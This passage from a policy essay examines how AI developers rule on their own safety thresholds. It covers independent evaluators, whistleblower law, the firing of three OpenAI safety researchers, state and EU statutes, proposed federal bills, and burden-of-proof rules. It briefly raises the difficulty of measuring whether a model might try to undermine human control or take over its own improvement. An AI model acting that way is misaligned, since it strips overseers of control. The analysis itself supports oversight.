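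Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). An evaluator may also be worth buying outright. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

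In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more accurate when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. No AI developer has accepted all of these conditions. Random assignment would also be harder to arrange in AI, since few organisations have the skills and those that do may not be interchangeable.

Even a fully independent evaluator would need something definite to check. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Where methods are this weak, an independent evaluator replaces the company's judgment with its own, which removes the company's bias but leaves much of the noise.

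### Employees who know more than the public

Employees often know whether a close ruling was honest, so protecting those who speak up could widen p − q a great deal with little effort. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

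This gap mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

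Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A company has good reason to dismiss people responsible for a real leak, but one that wanted to silence critics would probably give the same reason, so the dismissals are themselves a noisy signal.

The dismissals may have the same effect on other employees whichever account is right. Someone who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe will probably have fewer of them. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, OpenAI's embedded assessors will find it harder to learn what employees think, whatever their contracts allow.

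### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Like California's Senate Bill 53, which is already in force, it will make a published framework binding on large developers. It will also require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its requirements go further than those of the state laws, because signatories must build in a safety margin and, in most cases, have independent outsiders test their models.

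All three laws let the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They work mainly by raising L, the developer's loss if it is caught, and in the American states the increase is small. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a lenient ruling raises the chance of being caught by ten percentage points, the fine adds $100,000 to the expected penalty, which would hardly affect a decision worth billions. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, that is $1.8 billion, which adds $180 million to the expected penalty for the same ten-point increase. Bad publicity after a finding of guilt could cost more than either fine.

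A developer can break only the promises it has made, so these laws also make vague wording more attractive. Prosecutors could prove that a company broke a promise to pause at a stated number, but they would have almost nothing to prove if it had said only that it "would strongly consider" a pause. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking California's Senate Bill 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific, though OpenAI could still answer that the passage was ambiguous. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes and will often protect the sincere but self-serving judgments seen in the laboratory experiments. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

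### Bills that would move the decision to government

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals that would take some of the decision away from developers, although none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

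The British institute's Zero Energy test is evidence that a government body can check a capability well, at least in cybersecurity. The test took five months to build. A regulator doesn't lose sales when it rules that a model is dangerous, but it may depend on the developer for information, and its government may want domestic companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Gujarat's regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, even though its own inspectors had found other plants over the limit.

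Some developers also want more law. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic's own threshold for AI research has proved hard to measure. Enforcing a legal speed limit would also require measuring speed, and companies would have the same reason to dispute the measurement.

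### Numbers, margins and the burden of proof

Better drafting takes little effort and needs no new institution. A numerical trigger narrows the range of rulings that a company can defend. For example, OpenAI published its indicative marks for biology, so readers could compare GPT-6 Astra's scores with them. But a company can aim to stay just under a known number, as with the leases, or choose its method after seeing the results. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices, so a trigger of two would do little to settle whether the threshold had been crossed unless the policy also fixed the method in advance and required someone other than the company to apply it.

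A safety margin allows for error by setting the trigger below the dangerous level. The same margin covers less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a baseline, a sixfold buffer covers about ten months of progress. If progress were twice as fast, it would cover about five months, less than the six months Anthropic allows between risk reports.

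The burden of proof matters more than either when the evidence is unclear. METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The table shows how three possible rules would apply to a threshold of two if the interval's width stayed proportional to the estimate.

| When the safeguards apply | Lowest estimate that triggers them | Result for an estimate of 1.9 |
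|---|---|---|
| Unless the developer can show that progress has not doubled | About 1.4 | Safeguards |
| If the best estimate is that progress has doubled | 2 | No safeguards |
| Only if someone can show that progress has doubled | About 2.5 | No safeguards |

The same evidence leads to opposite rulings depending on who bears the burden of proof, even if everyone judges it correctly. That burden also affects developers' reasons to measure well. If someone else must prove that a model crossed the threshold, poor tests help the developer, because a wide uncertainty interval makes proof harder. A developer who must prove that the model did not cross it can honestly avoid the safeguards only by testing better.

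Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4 suggests that a duty to rule a capability out can work, because inconclusive evidence led to more safeguards. But the duty also burdens honest developers. A developer whose progress had sped up by half would have to act as though its pace had doubled if it couldn't rule that out. As models improve, tests may no longer rule anything out, which would give the developer a strong reason to change the rule. Anthropic's current policy no longer states how sure the company must be.

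Legislators face the same choice. An approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act could put the burden on the developer, depending on what the regulator asks it to show. Under a different draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). With evidence as uncertain as METR's, the government could rarely meet that standard until the danger was close.
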